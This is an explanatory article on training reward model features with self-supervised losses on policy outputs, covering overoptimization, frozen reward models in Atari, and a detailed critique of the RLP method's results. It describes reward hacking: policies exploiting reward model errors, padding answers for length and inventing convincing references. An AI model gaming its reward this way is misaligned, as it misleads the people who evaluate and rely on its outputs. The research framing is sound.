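# Self-supervised representation learning on policy outputs for reward models

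## Why reward models misjudge the outputs of the policies they train

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models and other systems on tasks where people can recognise good work more easily than define it. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called the reward model learns from those comparisons to score any response. Another network, the policy, then learns by reinforcement learning to produce responses with high scores. Comparisons cost money, so developers often collect them once, before the policy has changed much. The policy keeps changing during training, and by the end the reward model may have to score text unlike anything the annotators compared.

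Self-supervised representation learning on policy outputs is a family of methods meant to reduce these misjudgments without buying more labels. The policy's own responses (policy samples, from here on) are easy to generate, but nobody has marked which are better. These methods use them to train the reward model's features, the internal vector from which it computes its score. The hope is that scores computed from better features will stay accurate on the policy's new outputs.

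### From comparisons to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) set out the recipe that much later work follows. The team at OpenAI hired people to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. Each is a preference pair consisting of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The labels are noisy. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

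To learn from such pairs one needs a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The Bradley–Terry loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotators' actual choices:

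$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

Minimising the pairwise loss pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it does not fix their absolute level; Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the reference summaries averaged zero. The loss affects the scores of responses outside the training pairs only indirectly, through the parameters the model uses to score every response.

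That machinery has two parts. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that could already summarise and added a randomly initialized linear layer that outputs one number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the result as

$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

where $h_{x,y}$ is the feature vector that the network computes from the prompt and response, and $u$ is the reward head, a single list of weights. The head never sees the text. Two responses with the same features get the same score, whatever their words.

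### Optimizing the score moves the policy

In the reinforcement learning step, the policy $\pi$ generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

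Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the one the policy started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations often estimate the penalty token by token, from the difference between the policy's log-probability and the reference's. But the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the response.

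The penalty on the policy's drift exists largely because developers do not trust the reward model on outputs unlike those it was trained on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, includes it partly to stop the policy moving "too far from the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues give the same reason, and add that the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. But the policy cannot improve without some drift, so a penalty strong enough to prevent all drift would make the training pointless.

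Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the drift in statistical terms. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward model parameters that fit best, given unlimited labels, on pairs from the starting policy. Let $\theta^*$ be those that fit best on pairs from the current policy $\pi_i$. Then, on the current policy's pairs,

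$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

and the two sides are typically equal only at the first step. More labels of the old kind do not remove the gap. It persists because the network cannot represent human preferences exactly and has to choose where to be wrong, and the labelled responses make that choice.

They illustrate this with a toy task in which a response is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units. The reward model ranked points from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy on the current policy's points fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose at first and then fell. Because the network is deliberately small, the task supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. To correct the problem, they give more weight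 to existing labelled pairs whose responses the current policy would be likely to produce. One of their baselines is a variant of Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), which instead retrains the reward model on fresh policy samples.

In the general pattern, which researchers call overoptimization, the learned reward keeps rising while the gold reward, the trusted measure used to check it, stalls or falls. In experiments, the gold reward often comes from a much larger reward model used in place of human judgments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that overoptimization usually happens when a policy keeps being optimized against a fixed reward model.

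### A frozen reward model in Atari games

Video games keep their own score, which makes a reward model's errors easy to see. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses an example from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The reward model was a small image network that took the game screen as input, with the score blanked out. It learned from up to 6,800 comparisons per game between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most of the experiments, a program labelled these comparisons using the true game score. Normally the agent and the reward model trained together, with new comparisons added as the agent's play changed.

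Ibarz and colleagues froze a fully trained reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The frozen model did not significantly help in any of the nine games, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than an agent with a reward model that kept training alongside it. The predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed.

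In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, the frozen reward model had learned from an earlier agent's play throughout its training, from clumsy to competent, but the new agent found other behaviour. Coverage is relative to a particular policy, so a reward model that has seen plenty of one agent's behaviour can still be exploited by the next. They found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen, because annotators giving live feedback could mark down a loophole once it became common in the agent's play. Even with a frozen model, six of the nine games did not show this failure.

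An appendix to the same paper describes an early attempt to improve a reward model with unlabelled data from the policy. Ibarz and colleagues treated every screen the agent saw as an unlabelled data point and applied a semi-supervised method from image classification. The method did little to reduce the number of labels needed, and it made training less stable. They could not tell whether this particular method was a poor fit for Atari images or whether the approach works badly for reward learning in general, perhaps because small changes on the screen can mean large changes in reward.

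### Why work on the features

Suppose the features are fixed and only the reward head is learned. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this case, assuming that the true reward is itself linear in the features, with head $u^*$. They show that the fitted head $\hat{u}$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

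$$\|\hat{u} - u^*\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta h_i\, \Delta h_i^{\top}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $d$ the number of features and $\Delta h_i$ the difference between the two feature vectors in pair $i$. The left-hand side looks like an ordinary distance and is something weaker. It counts an error in the head only along directions in which the labelled pairs differed. If no pair differed along some direction $v$, an error of any size along $v$ costs nothing.

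Suppose a reward model has two features, helpfulness and length, and the two responses in every labelled pair have the same length. Changing the length weight then shifts both scores in a pair equally, so the loss stays the same. Gradient descent never moves that weight from its random initial value, because each update is a multiple of some feature difference $\Delta h_i$, whose length component is zero. (Weight decay would shrink the weight to zero, which is just as unfounded if people do care about length.) If the weight is slightly positive, a policy trained on the score can raise it by writing longer responses, even though the preference data contains no evidence that people prefer them.

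Zhu and colleagues prove that, in some cases, a policy that picks the highest-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparison pairs above one. A pessimistic version, which discounts responses that the data represent poorly, has a shortfall that shrinks as the number of pairs grows. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes a similar argument about reward hacking in general. It proposes that optimization drives policies into the "null space of the proxy evaluator", the changes in a response that do not affect the evaluator's score.

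Real reward models usually train their features too, which the linear analysis leaves out. Razin and colleagues come closer to practice. They ask what one gradient step on a labelled pair does to the score of some other response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$. With the features held fixed, the answer is

$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle$$

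where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number, larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The new response's score rises if its features point more towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one. Its wording matters only through its features.

Implicit reward models, by contrast, have no reward head. They score a response by how much more probable it is under a trained language model than under a reference model, and the effect of a training step on them depends on the particular tokens. In one experiment, the preferred responses expressed agreement with a statement, the rejected ones expressed disagreement, and the test used paraphrases. Explicit reward models, which have a reward head, ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, while implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly.

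Good features can therefore help a reward model apply a preference to words it has never seen, but not in every case. Across six language models trained on general chat data, explicit reward models ranked 75% of held-out pairs correctly, 67% after paraphrase or translation, and 62% on mathematics and code. Implicit models did better on mathematics and code, at 72%. Explicit models trained on mathematics fell to 51% outside it, close to chance. A drifting policy may be changing its phrasing or its substance, and the case for retraining the features is strongest where the existing ones fail to place its responses near labelled responses of similar quality.

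### Objectives that need no labels

A self-supervised objective is a training loss that can be computed from unlabelled data alone. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which such an objective first trains an encoder and the scarce labels are then used to train a small head or for further fine-tuning. A reward model already has this structure, with the language model as the encoder and the reward head on top.

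The simplest approach is to train the network to give similar features to two views of the same thing. With images, the views might be two crops of one photograph. With policy samples, they might be two responses to one prompt. Training treats whatever differs between the views as noise, so the choice of views determines what information the network discards. Two responses to one prompt can differ in quality, so this training may discard information the reward model needs. The objective also has a degenerate solution, in which the network gives every input the same features and all views match perfectly.

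Contrastive objectives rule out that collapse, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains, by also pushing unrelated inputs apart. The best-known is InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. In a common form, with features $h$ for one view, $h_0$ for its partner and $h_1,\dots,h_K$ for unrelated inputs, or negatives, it is

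$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp\big(s(h,h_0)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp\big(s(h,h_j)/\tau\big)}\right]$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss separates near matches. This is the loss for a multiple-choice question: which of these $K+1$ candidates is the partner? Collapsed features can only guess, and score $\log(K+1)$. Van den Oord and colleagues show that $\log(K+1)$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two views, so a lower loss guarantees that the features share more information. What information depends on the negatives. In their speech experiments a linear classifier on the learned features identified speech sounds with 65% accuracy, against 28% for an untrained network and 75% for a fully supervised one. Accuracy dropped to 57% when the negatives came from recordings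 of mixed speakers and never from the current recording, presumably because recognising the voice was then enough to find the partner.

Language models are already trained by prediction. Next-token training minimises $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the summed negative log-probability of each token given those before it. Masked prediction hides some tokens and recovers them from the text on both sides. In a control task, the network might predict the next state from the current state and action. In each case the features have to keep whatever helps to reconstruct the data, including much that has no bearing on quality. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore predicted future features instead of raw observations. An image may hold thousands of bits of information, of which its category among 1,024 accounts for only ten.

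Distribution alignment works on whole collections of responses. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry loss that measures the distance between the features of labelled responses and those of policy samples, and training minimizes the two together. If the features overlap, the reward head no longer has to extrapolate, but this holds only if the overlap comes from removing irrelevant differences. If the policy has become much better than the model that wrote the labelled responses, or much worse in a new way, forcing the features to overlap could erase the differences in quality that the reward model should be scoring.

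### Coverage, accuracy and exploitability

All these objectives put policy samples into the data that shape the features, so they almost automatically improve coverage, which is how far those data include the kinds of response the policy now produces. Better coverage does not guarantee accurate scores, because the network can learn from an unlabelled response what the policy's text looks like, but not whether the text is good. Even labelled responses can mislead when there are few of them. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single labelled sample of a poor response can be enough to make many preference-optimization algorithms fail badly, because their treatment of that response then depends on one noisy label.

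To measure a reward model's preference accuracy on policy samples, evaluators draw pairs from the current policy, obtain a trusted judgment on each, and count how often the reward model agrees. Accuracy on the original test pairs is no substitute, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference between the two the reward-model generalization gap. Missing coverage does not necessarily cause a gap. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model on questions with an answer key, and the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true share of correct answers for all 100 training steps, although the reward had been calibrated without any of that policy's answers. This result covers only calibration over a short run, but it was measured on the policy's own responses.

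Exploitability is how much learned reward an optimizer can gain, at a given optimization strength, without a matching gain in gold reward. A reward model can be accurate and still exploitable, because accuracy is an average over pairs, while an optimizer selects the highest-scoring responses. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly except one kind of bad response, which it scores above all others and which appears once in a thousand samples. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so the model's accuracy is about 99.8%. But best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, would select a bad response about 63% of the time at n = 1,000.

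One optimizer might exploit a reward model error that another never finds. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient, the standard reinforcement learning method for language models, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. They prove that wrong scores barely affect the policy if the misjudged responses are improbable enough, but the probability threshold for this guarantee shrinks exponentially with training time. Other errors are harmless because they concern responses that already score below the policy's average. Some errors even help, since an undeservedly low score for a mediocre response can stop the policy from settling on it. Ordinary accuracy counts all these errors equally. Measures that weight errors by their expected harm typically predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did,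 but the correlation could still be weak.

Measuring how exploitable a reward model is requires an optimizer as well as a test set. Evaluators have to run the optimizer at increasing strength and plot gold reward against learned reward, as studies of overoptimization do.

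## Two responses as two views: the RLP method

A policy can give many slightly different answers to the same prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) uses pairs of these answers as the two views for multi-view learning. Its method, Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), appears to be the first to train a language reward model's features on the policy's own unlabelled responses. One variant, RLP-UML (unsupervised multi-view learning), adds a self-supervised loss on pairs of responses. The other, RLP-SPG (synthetic preference generation), keeps the usual loss and gives the policy's responses synthetic preference labels.

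### Five steps

Both variants add a second round to ordinary RLHF:

1. Collect preference pairs from annotators.
2. Train a reward model on them with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. Train a policy against that reward model.
4. Draw ten responses from the trained policy for each unlabelled prompt, and retrain the reward model on these samples together with the original preference pairs.
5. Go back to the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and train a new policy against the retrained reward model.

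Lang and colleagues use response length to explain why the fourth step is needed. In AlpacaFarm, the research framework they built on, reinforcement learning lengthened the average response from 278 characters to 637. (They give the second figure in tokens, apparently by mistake.) A reward model trained on the shorter responses then has to score the longer ones.

The policy in the fifth step starts over, and the retrained reward model stays fixed during the policy's training. The new policy may not drift in the same direction as the old one, and in some of Ibarz and colleagues' Atari games the new agent did not. RLP assumes that two policies trained from the same starting model on the same prompts will end up with similar responses.

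### The multi-view information bottleneck

The loss in RLP-UML comes from *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta et al., 2020). The paper's motivating example is two photographs of one object from different angles. Either photograph is enough to identify the object, so anything visible in only one of them, such as the angle, is not needed to identify it. A network can therefore discard whatever the two views do not share, without using labels.

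The argument uses mutual information, written $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the views and $q$ the thing one eventually wants to predict. The views are mutually redundant if, given either one, the other adds nothing about $q$:

$$I(q; v_1 \mid v_2) = I(q; v_2 \mid v_1) = 0$$

Now let $z_1$ be an encoding of the first view. The information it holds about that view splits into two parts:

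$$I(v_1; z_1) = \underbrace{I(v_1; z_1 \mid v_2)}_{\text{found only in } v_1} + \underbrace{I(v_2; z_1)}_{\text{shared with } v_2}$$

Under mutual redundancy, the shared part contains all the information about $q$, so it is safe to remove the private part. Because both parts are hard to compute, Federici and colleagues replace each with a bound. The private part is at most the KL divergence between the encodings of the two views, and the shared part is at least $I(z_1; z_2)$.

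Lang and colleagues take $v_1 = (x, y_1)$ and $v_2 = (x, y_2)$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two of the policy's responses to the prompt $x$. The retrained reward model minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ -I(z_1; z_2) + D_{\text{SKL}}\big(p(z \mid v_1)\,\|\,p(z \mid v_2)\big) \Big], \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

The Bradley–Terry term uses the human preference pairs, and the bracket uses the policy samples. Each encoding is a Gaussian distribution instead of a single vector. Two small three-layer networks take the output of the reward model's final transformer layer as input. One outputs the mean, and the other outputs the spread in each dimension. $D_{\text{SKL}}$ is the KL divergence averaged over its two directions. It is zero when the two encodings are identical and grows as the encodings become more different.

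The mutual information term guards against collapse, because encodings that are the same for every response carry no information about one another. To estimate it, Lang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon estimator, which trains an extra network $T$, the critic, to tell matched pairs of encodings from mismatched ones:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{JS}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[\log \sigma(T(z_1,z_2))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[\log\big(1-\sigma(T(z_1,z_2))\big)\big]$$

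This estimator trains a critic to judge whether two encodings belong together, whereas InfoNCE trains it to pick the matching encoding from several candidates. A critic that can only guess scores about −1.39, and a perfect one scores zero. Raising the score makes matched encodings easier to recognise, although the score is not itself an amount of information. In RLP, a matched pair is two responses to one prompt, and a mismatched pair would normally come from two different prompts.

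When the views are redundant, the method can be very effective. Federici and colleagues made two views of each handwritten digit by shifting, rotating and corrupting the image slightly. With one labelled example per digit, a linear classifier on the resulting encodings reached 97.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 54.0% without the divergence term, and to 81.8% with InfoNCE in place of the Jensen–Shannon estimator. They also report that giving the divergence term a large weight at the beginning, when the critic is still untrained, collapses the encodings to a constant. They therefore began with a weight of about one ten-thousandth and raised it gradually. Lang and colleagues do not describe such a schedule.

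### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

All the policies and reward models in the RLP experiments started from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model from Meta with seven billion parameters. AlpacaFarm supplied 10,000 demonstrations for the initial fine-tuning, 10,000 prompts with preference pairs, and 20,000 unlabelled prompts. The experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for reinforcement learning, and the baseline is also called PPO. The win rates below are against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

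| Method | AlpacaFarm, simulated judges | AlpacaFarm, human judges | LLMBar | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no RL | 36.7 | 44.3 | 42.4 | 50.0 |
| Best-of-n | 45.0 | 50.7 | 43.4 | 52.5 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| RLP-UML | 49.1 | 56.5 | 48.5 | 61.3 |
| RLP-SPG | 50.2 | 57.4 | 50.5 | 62.5 |

The simulated judges are commercial language models prompted to give a preference. They also labelled the training pairs for the models they judged, while the models in the human column learned from human labels. Both variants beat PPO in every column. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, they scored 37.6 and 37.3, while PPO scored 36.9.

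These margins are small relative to sampling error. A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With AlpacaFarm's 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points for each win rate and, treating two methods' results as independent, about 2.5 points for the difference between them. RLP-UML's lead of 2.3 points is less than one standard error, and RLP-SPG's lead of 3.4 points is about 1.4 standard errors. A 2.3-point lead would need about 3,800 prompts to reach two standard errors. Both methods answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could give a more precise estimate, but this can't be done from the published totals.

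The smaller benchmarks add little evidence. RLP-UML leads by one prompt out of 100 on LLMBar (standard error 5 points) and by three out of 80 on Vicuna (standard error 5.5 points). Vicuna is also not an independent test, because AlpacaFarm's 805 prompts already include it. The human column is better evidence because it comes from separate training data and different judges, but the leads there are only 1.4 and 2.3 points.

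None of this accounts for variation between training runs. Reinforcement learning can give noticeably different policies from different random seeds, and Lang and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also took the AlpacaFarm baseline figures from the AlpacaFarm paper. The consistent direction of the results makes a small benefit plausible, but its size is unknown.

### Does the bottleneck matter?

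To test the choice of loss, Lang and colleagues replaced the bracketed term with each of three alternatives. InfoMax maximizes the information between a single response and its encoding. Two-view mutual information keeps $-I(z_1;z_2)$ and drops the divergence. The contrastive loss treats the same pairs of responses as matching examples.

| Representation loss | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
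| InfoMax | 44.4 | 46.5 |
| Two-view mutual information | 48.1 | 47.5 |
| Contrastive | 48.2 | 46.5 |
| Multi-view information bottleneck | 49.1 | 48.5 |

Lang and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing what they call superficial information. Comparing the full loss with two-view mutual information isolates the effect of this removal, and the difference is one point on each benchmark, which is well within the noise on AlpacaFarm. The same change in the loss raised accuracy by 43 points on the handwritten digits with one label per class. Win rates and classification accuracy are different measures, and a policy trained on a better reward model need not improve in proportion. Still, nothing in the RLP results resembles the effect the theory predicts when its assumption holds.

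InfoMax is the one clear outlier, scoring 4.7 points below the full loss (a little under two standard errors) and 2.4 below plain PPO. Its objective trains the network to keep every detail of a response, and the result is weak evidence that this is bad for a reward model.

Lang and colleagues also report no run that retrained the reward model on the human pairs alone. PPO used the original reward model, while every RLP policy used a retrained one, so some of the gain could come from the extra round of training, regardless of which loss was added.

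### The problem of quality

Lang and colleagues describe the two views as preserving the same task-relevant information. For a reward model, this assumption is false whenever one response is better, because the model's task is to rank responses to the same prompt. Two photographs of a cat both show a cat, but two answers to a question can differ in correctness. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the policy answers "Canberra" once and "Sydney" once, the responses share a topic but differ in precisely what a reward model is meant to detect.

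The way RLP constructs its views makes the difficulty sharper. The policy generates each response separately, so once the prompt is fixed, one response carries no information about the other. All the information that the views share is then the prompt:

$$I(v_1; v_2) = H(x) + I(y_1; y_2 \mid x) = H(x)$$

where $H(x)$, the entropy, is the amount of information in the prompt. A perfect multi-view bottleneck keeps what the views share and discards everything else. Here it would keep the prompt and discard the response. It might still retain that some prompts are easy and usually get good answers, but a score that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the Bradley–Terry loss. So the ideal encoding, under the method's own objective, would be useless for ranking.

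Federici and colleagues prove a bound for imperfectly redundant views:

$$I(q; z_1) \ge I(q; v_1, v_2) - I(v_1; v_2 \mid z_1) - I(q; v_1 \mid v_2) - I(q; v_2 \mid v_1)$$

The last two terms measure how far the views are from being redundant. If $q$ is the quality of the first response, $I(q; v_1 \mid v_2)$ is all the information about its quality that the prompt doesn't determine. Subtracting this term leaves a guarantee that covers only what the prompt contributes.

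A small example shows the pressure on the network. Suppose the encodings have unit variance in both dimensions, the first coordinate of the mean is the topic, and the second is quality. The better response has mean $(2, 0.5)$ and the worse one $(2, -0.5)$. For Gaussians with unit variance, the divergence is half the squared distance between the means:

$$D_{\text{SKL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2-2)^2 + (0.5+0.5)^2\big] = 0.5$$

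This penalty comes entirely from the quality difference, so moving both means to $(2, 0)$ reduces it to zero. The mutual information term does not counteract this change, because the critic identifies matched pairs by their topic, and a quality difference between two separately generated responses does not help identify them.

The loss might still do some good by reducing the reward model's sensitivity to formatting. If the policy uses bullet points in half its responses, many pairs will differ in whether they have them, and the loss will train the encoder to ignore bullet points. A reward model less sensitive to formatting would be harder to exploit through it. But the loss doesn't distinguish formatting from correctness, since both vary between responses to the same prompt. It also does nothing about a habit that all the responses share. If every response has become twice as long, both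 views are long, and the loss doesn't train the encoder to ignore length.

Federici and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by pairing photographs with sketches from the same labelled class, so that the views would agree on the label. The equivalent for a reward model would be to pair responses of equal quality, which requires the judgments that RLP is meant to avoid. In another experiment, they paired photographs with user-written tags that did not always indicate the subject. A heavier divergence term helped when labels were scarce but slightly reduced accuracy when all the labels were available, probably because the views were not fully redundant. When they corrupted nearly all the pixels in the digit images, performance got worse.

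### Two things that protect quality

RLP-UML did not produce a useless reward model, and its design suggests why. The human preference pairs are the first protection. If, in the same example, the reward head read the encoding's means and gave the quality coordinate a weight of one, the score difference would be one point, which corresponds to a 73% preference and a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.31. Erasing quality would raise that loss by 0.38, to 0.69, but would reduce the divergence term by only 0.25, because $\lambda$ halves it. The network can also shrink the quality coordinate tenfold and increase the head's weight on it tenfold, which reduces the divergence to 0.005 without changing the score difference.

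The other protection is that the bottleneck acts on a separate encoding. In RLP, the reward head reads the final-layer features rather than $z$, which the two small networks compute from those features. These networks can learn to discard information about quality while the features keep it. Once they do, the loss no longer acts on the feature directions that carry this information.

Both protections have drawbacks. The preference pairs preserve only the quality differences that appear in them. Suppose the policy has learned to invent convincing references, and the annotators never saw any. The difference between an honest answer and one with an invented reference then appears only in the policy samples, where the divergence term tends to remove it and no label counteracts this. These new flaws are the reason for retraining on policy samples. The separate encoding protects the features only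 to the extent that it absorbs the loss, and to that extent the loss cannot improve them either.

There is some evidence that response quality does show in a network's deeper layers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy's hidden states for pairs of responses. The states were less similar when one response was preferred and the other rejected than when both had the same label, and this gap widened with depth. The study examined a policy rather than a reward model, but RLP attaches its loss at the deepest layer of a network with the same architecture.

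Testing the retrained reward model on pairs of policy samples for the same prompt could settle the question. If the bottleneck erases information about quality, the model's preference accuracy should fall as $\lambda$ rises. Lang and colleagues report the win rates of the policies trained with this model, but not its accuracy.

### Making up the labels instead

RLP-SPG assumes that some of the ten responses are better than others and that the most common answer is probably among the better ones, whereas RLP-UML treats responses to the same prompt as interchangeable. A smaller language model groups responses that mean the same thing by checking whether each implies the other. If the largest group contains at least half the responses, the method takes the highest-scoring member of that group as the preferred response and a random response from outside it as the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry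 loss then includes these synthetic pairs alongside the human ones.

The threshold filters out open-ended prompts. For a request to describe the reign of Charles II, the largest group contained one response in ten, so RLP-SPG skipped it. For a request to summarize a news article in a tweet, the largest group contained nine in ten. The loss allows both variants at once, but Lang and colleagues tested them separately to save computation.

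They also checked how often several kinds of synthetic label agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator:

| Source of the synthetic labels | Agreement with annotator | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy judges two responses | 52 | 46.0 |
| Original reward model ranks two responses | 56 | 48.9 |
| Largest group, no threshold | 55 | 48.7 |
| Largest group with threshold (RLP-SPG) | 59 | 50.2 |

The second row is the paper's most informative result on reward model accuracy. The original reward model judged pairs of policy samples with 56% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Pairs from a single policy are often nearly equal in quality, so even a good reward model might not do very well on them. But the result is consistent with the worry that the reward model could barely distinguish the new policy's better responses from its worse ones.

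The win rate in that row is a bigger problem for RLP-UML. Training the reward model on its own predictions, which contain no new information about human preferences, led to a policy that scored 48.9%, compared with 49.1% for RLP-UML. If self-labelling achieves nearly the same gain, the gain is weak evidence that the multi-view loss improved the features.

RLP-SPG's labels have their own bias. The preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the retrained reward model may have learned to favour length. Lang and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a question about what drawers to have for clothes. The RLP-SPG policy listed ten, including one for first-aid kits and sewing supplies and another for "a laundry bin or ironing board". They call this answer more comprehensive, but the policy could equally have been padding it for a judge that scores long answers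 higher. The win rates are not corrected for length.

Majority voting is also a poor defence against overoptimization. A policy that has learned to exploit the reward model will do so in most of its responses, so those responses may well form the largest group. RLP-SPG would then label that group as preferred and pick the example from it that the old reward model scored highest.

### What later work found

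The RLP results are now mainly of historical interest. The policies were small and were trained on data from 2023, and the reference model was already dated when the paper appeared. Lang and colleagues note that they did not try larger models or languages other than English.

A year later, Ackermann and colleagues used RLP as a baseline for their method of reweighting old preference pairs. The RLP paper gives a web address for its code, but Ackermann and colleagues could not find a public implementation, so they wrote their own. They implemented only RLP-SPG because it had done better in the original experiments. The judge was a large reward model that had also labelled the training data.

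RLP-SPG did worse than PPO in three of the four settings. In summarization, it won 57.1% of comparisons when using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, while PPO won 62.9%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, RLP-SPG won 72.8% and PPO won 80.5%. On short chatbot prompts, RLP-SPG won 60.8% with Qwen and PPO won 66.1%, but with Pythia RLP-SPG did better, winning 23.6% to PPO's 21.3%. The reweighting method beat PPO in all four settings.

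The comparison was not perfectly even. In summarization, PPO trained on 300,000 samples and RLP-SPG on 200,000, although the reweighting method also did better than PPO with 200,000. Ackermann and colleagues tried to improve RLP's results with a larger model for grouping the responses and a lower threshold, and both helped slightly. They also restricted the chatbot task to short responses, which may have removed an advantage that RLP-SPG got from length in the original experiments.

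Their repeated runs give reason to doubt the original results. Across three seeds of the Pythia summarization experiment, RLP-SPG's win rate had a standard deviation of 9.7 points, compared with 2.7 for PPO. If runs on LLaMA-7B varied by a similar amount, a lead of two or three points from a single run would be very weak evidence of an improvement.

The multi-view variant has had less scrutiny. Ackermann and colleagues did not test it, and Huang and colleagues cite its mutual information loss as an earlier response to distribution shift, then propose a different approach. The closest later evidence concerns InfoRM, a reward model that also uses an information bottleneck but has no paired views. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that a policy trained against InfoRM on mathematics problems lost accuracy sharply. Many of the policy's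 solutions were cut short or left out the required final-answer format, so no answer could be extracted. InfoRM's compression may have removed the information needed to detect a missing answer, but the experiment did not check this.

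## Contrastive training: from response pairs to telling policies apart

RLP's multi-view loss trains a reward model to give similar features to two answers to the same prompt, even when one answer is better. Contrastive losses also push the features of some pairs apart, so what the network learns depends on the choice of pairs. Two papers from 2024 built their pairs from labelled preference data. In 2025, Policy Discriminative Learning (POLAR) built them from unlabelled text, treating two responses from the same policy as a match and responses from different policies as a mismatch.

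### Pushing every response apart

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 comparisons between answers, covering helpfulness and harmlessness. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained a reward model on it and plotted the features in two dimensions, the preferred and rejected responses overlapped heavily. They concluded that the model was missing subtle differences, and added a contrastive term to the usual loss:

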